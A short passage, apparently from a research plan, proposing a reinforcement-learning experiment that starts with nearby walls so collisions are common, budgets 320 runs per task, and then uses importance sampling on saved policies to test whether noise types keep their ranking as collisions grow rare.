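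The experiment should begin with walls close enough for collisions to be common. At about 40 runs each, the eight main combinations would take 320 runs per task, far fewer than the 6,000 agents López and Cruz trained. The researchers could then move the walls farther away and use importance sampling on saved policies to check whether the noises keep the same ranking as collisions become rare.
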